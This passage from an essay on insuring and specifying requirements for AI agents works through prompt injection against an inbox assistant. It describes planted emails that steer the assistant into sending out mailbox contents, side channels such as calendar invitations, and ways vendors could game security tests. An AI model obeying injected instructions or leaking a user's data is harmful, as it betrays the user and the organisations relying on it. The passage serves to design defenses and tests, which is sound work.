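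Insurers have priced a new technology with very little data before. Nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. This precedent is encouraging, but nobody was searching the reactors for a weakness to exploit. Insurers that rely on fixed tests of agents will also struggle to judge how well those agents resist attackers who adapt.

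Failures that hit many customers together are even harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. Expected claims are $10 million. If attacks are independent, $20 million will cover the claims in more than 99% of years. But if every customer uses the same model and one planted message works on all of them, the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion to cover the claims instead of $20 million. If each dollar of reserves beyond the expected loss costs eight cents a year, the break-even premium rises from $10,800 per policy to $89,200.

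Real agents fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. But each company offers several models, customers use them with different tools, and vendors can often fix a weakness quickly.

This gives insurers another reason to favor isolation. An injection that works on every copy of a model still can't add a step to a plan that ordinary software has already fixed. Isolation should therefore reduce the worst losses even more than the average loss, and the discount should reflect both. However, the isolation software could have its own flaw, which would affect everyone who uses it.

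For now, insurers mostly protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. That exclusion is awkward to apply to prompt injection. If an assistant obeys a planted email, the insurer could blame the model for obeying, while the customer could blame the vendor for leaving out isolation. Trout and colleagues warn that without good logs, such exclusions only move the uncertainty from the policy to the claims process. An employer might pay for coverage for years before learning that it excludes the most likely attack.

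### When lawyers replace engineers

Insurers profit from paying out less, and preventing attacks is only one way to do that. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. After a data breach, a company with cyber insurance often calls a hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer who brings in the technical investigators. The company may suppress the findings because they could prove negligence in court.

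Suppose an insurer can spend $100,000 on engineers who will prevent $150,000 of claims, or on lawyers who will reduce settlements by $200,000. It will choose the lawyers, although they make nobody safer. This is another example of what Anderson called dumping risk. Secrecy about a prompt injection could be especially harmful, because a planted email that worked on one company may work on thousands of others until the vendor learns about it.

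Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, and that insurers require a detailed technical report before settling major claims. Both proposals are sensible, but insurers have little reason to adopt the second on their own, because the report could help someone sue their customer. Trout and colleagues list help in court among the benefits of certification. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, so they would benefit if insurers relied more on certificates.

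### Two requirements for the inbox assistant

Buyers, regulators and insurers can specify an outcome and leave the vendor to achieve it, or they can specify a method. Trout and colleagues compare the first to asking how quickly a car can stop, and the second to asking whether it has brakes.

A buyer of the inbox assistant might specify this outcome:

> In tests with instructions planted in emails, the rate at which the assistant sends mailbox contents to a recipient the user did not approve must be below one in 1,000 attempts.

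A vendor could meet this requirement cheaply by training a classifier to recognize the test emails. The assistant would pass but remain vulnerable to new wordings. The vendor could also submit a version with safer settings than the one it sells. To catch both tricks, the buyer should have testers buy an ordinary subscription, keep the default settings and write new attacks, revising any that fail.

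The word "approve" creates a subtler loophole, because the vendor could add a confirmation prompt before every email and count each click as approval. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such requests, creating an "illusion of oversight". Testers can measure the effect by simulating a user who approves 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did. If the planted email leads the agent to ask for confirmation in half of the attempts, the attack success rate is 43%, not zero.

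The test also has to include harmless tasks, or a vendor could pass by making the assistant ignore all mail from strangers. It has to be large, too, because even if no attack succeeds, the buyer needs about 3,000 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the true attack success rate is below one in 1,000. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks, so the first buyer might have to pay to build one.

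The alternative is to specify a method:

> Software outside the model must prevent text in a stranger's email from determining who receives mailbox contents.

This is a narrow form of isolation. It resembles the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of limiting outgoing email to approved recipients, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. But if a vendor applied the check only to the tool that sends email, the assistant could still put the salary list in a calendar invitation or a web address. The vendor could also approve everyone who has ever written to the user, which would include the attacker once the planted email arrived.

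Testers can catch these shortcuts without fooling the model. They replace the model that reads strangers' emails with a simple program that produces whatever output an attacker would want. They put a unique phrase in the mailbox, have the program try to send it out through every available tool, and watch for it at addresses they control. If the phrase arrives even once, the software has failed. This test costs much less to run than thousands of realistic attacks, and retraining the model can't improve the result.

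But the method can fail to prevent harm even if the vendor follows it honestly. A planted email might make the assistant include a colleague's salary in a message the user wanted to send to a client. The software would allow this because the user chose the recipient. The outcome test would also miss it unless the buyer reworded the test to cover private information sent to approved recipients.

Requiring isolation can also waste money if models become so resistant to prompt injection that it prevents very little harm. A buyer can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date for the requirement or by exempting products that meet a much stricter outcome standard.

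A government department with 100,000 mailboxes could afford to require both the outcome and the method. The consulting firm could not pay for the tests, but it could ask the vendor for the department's test results.
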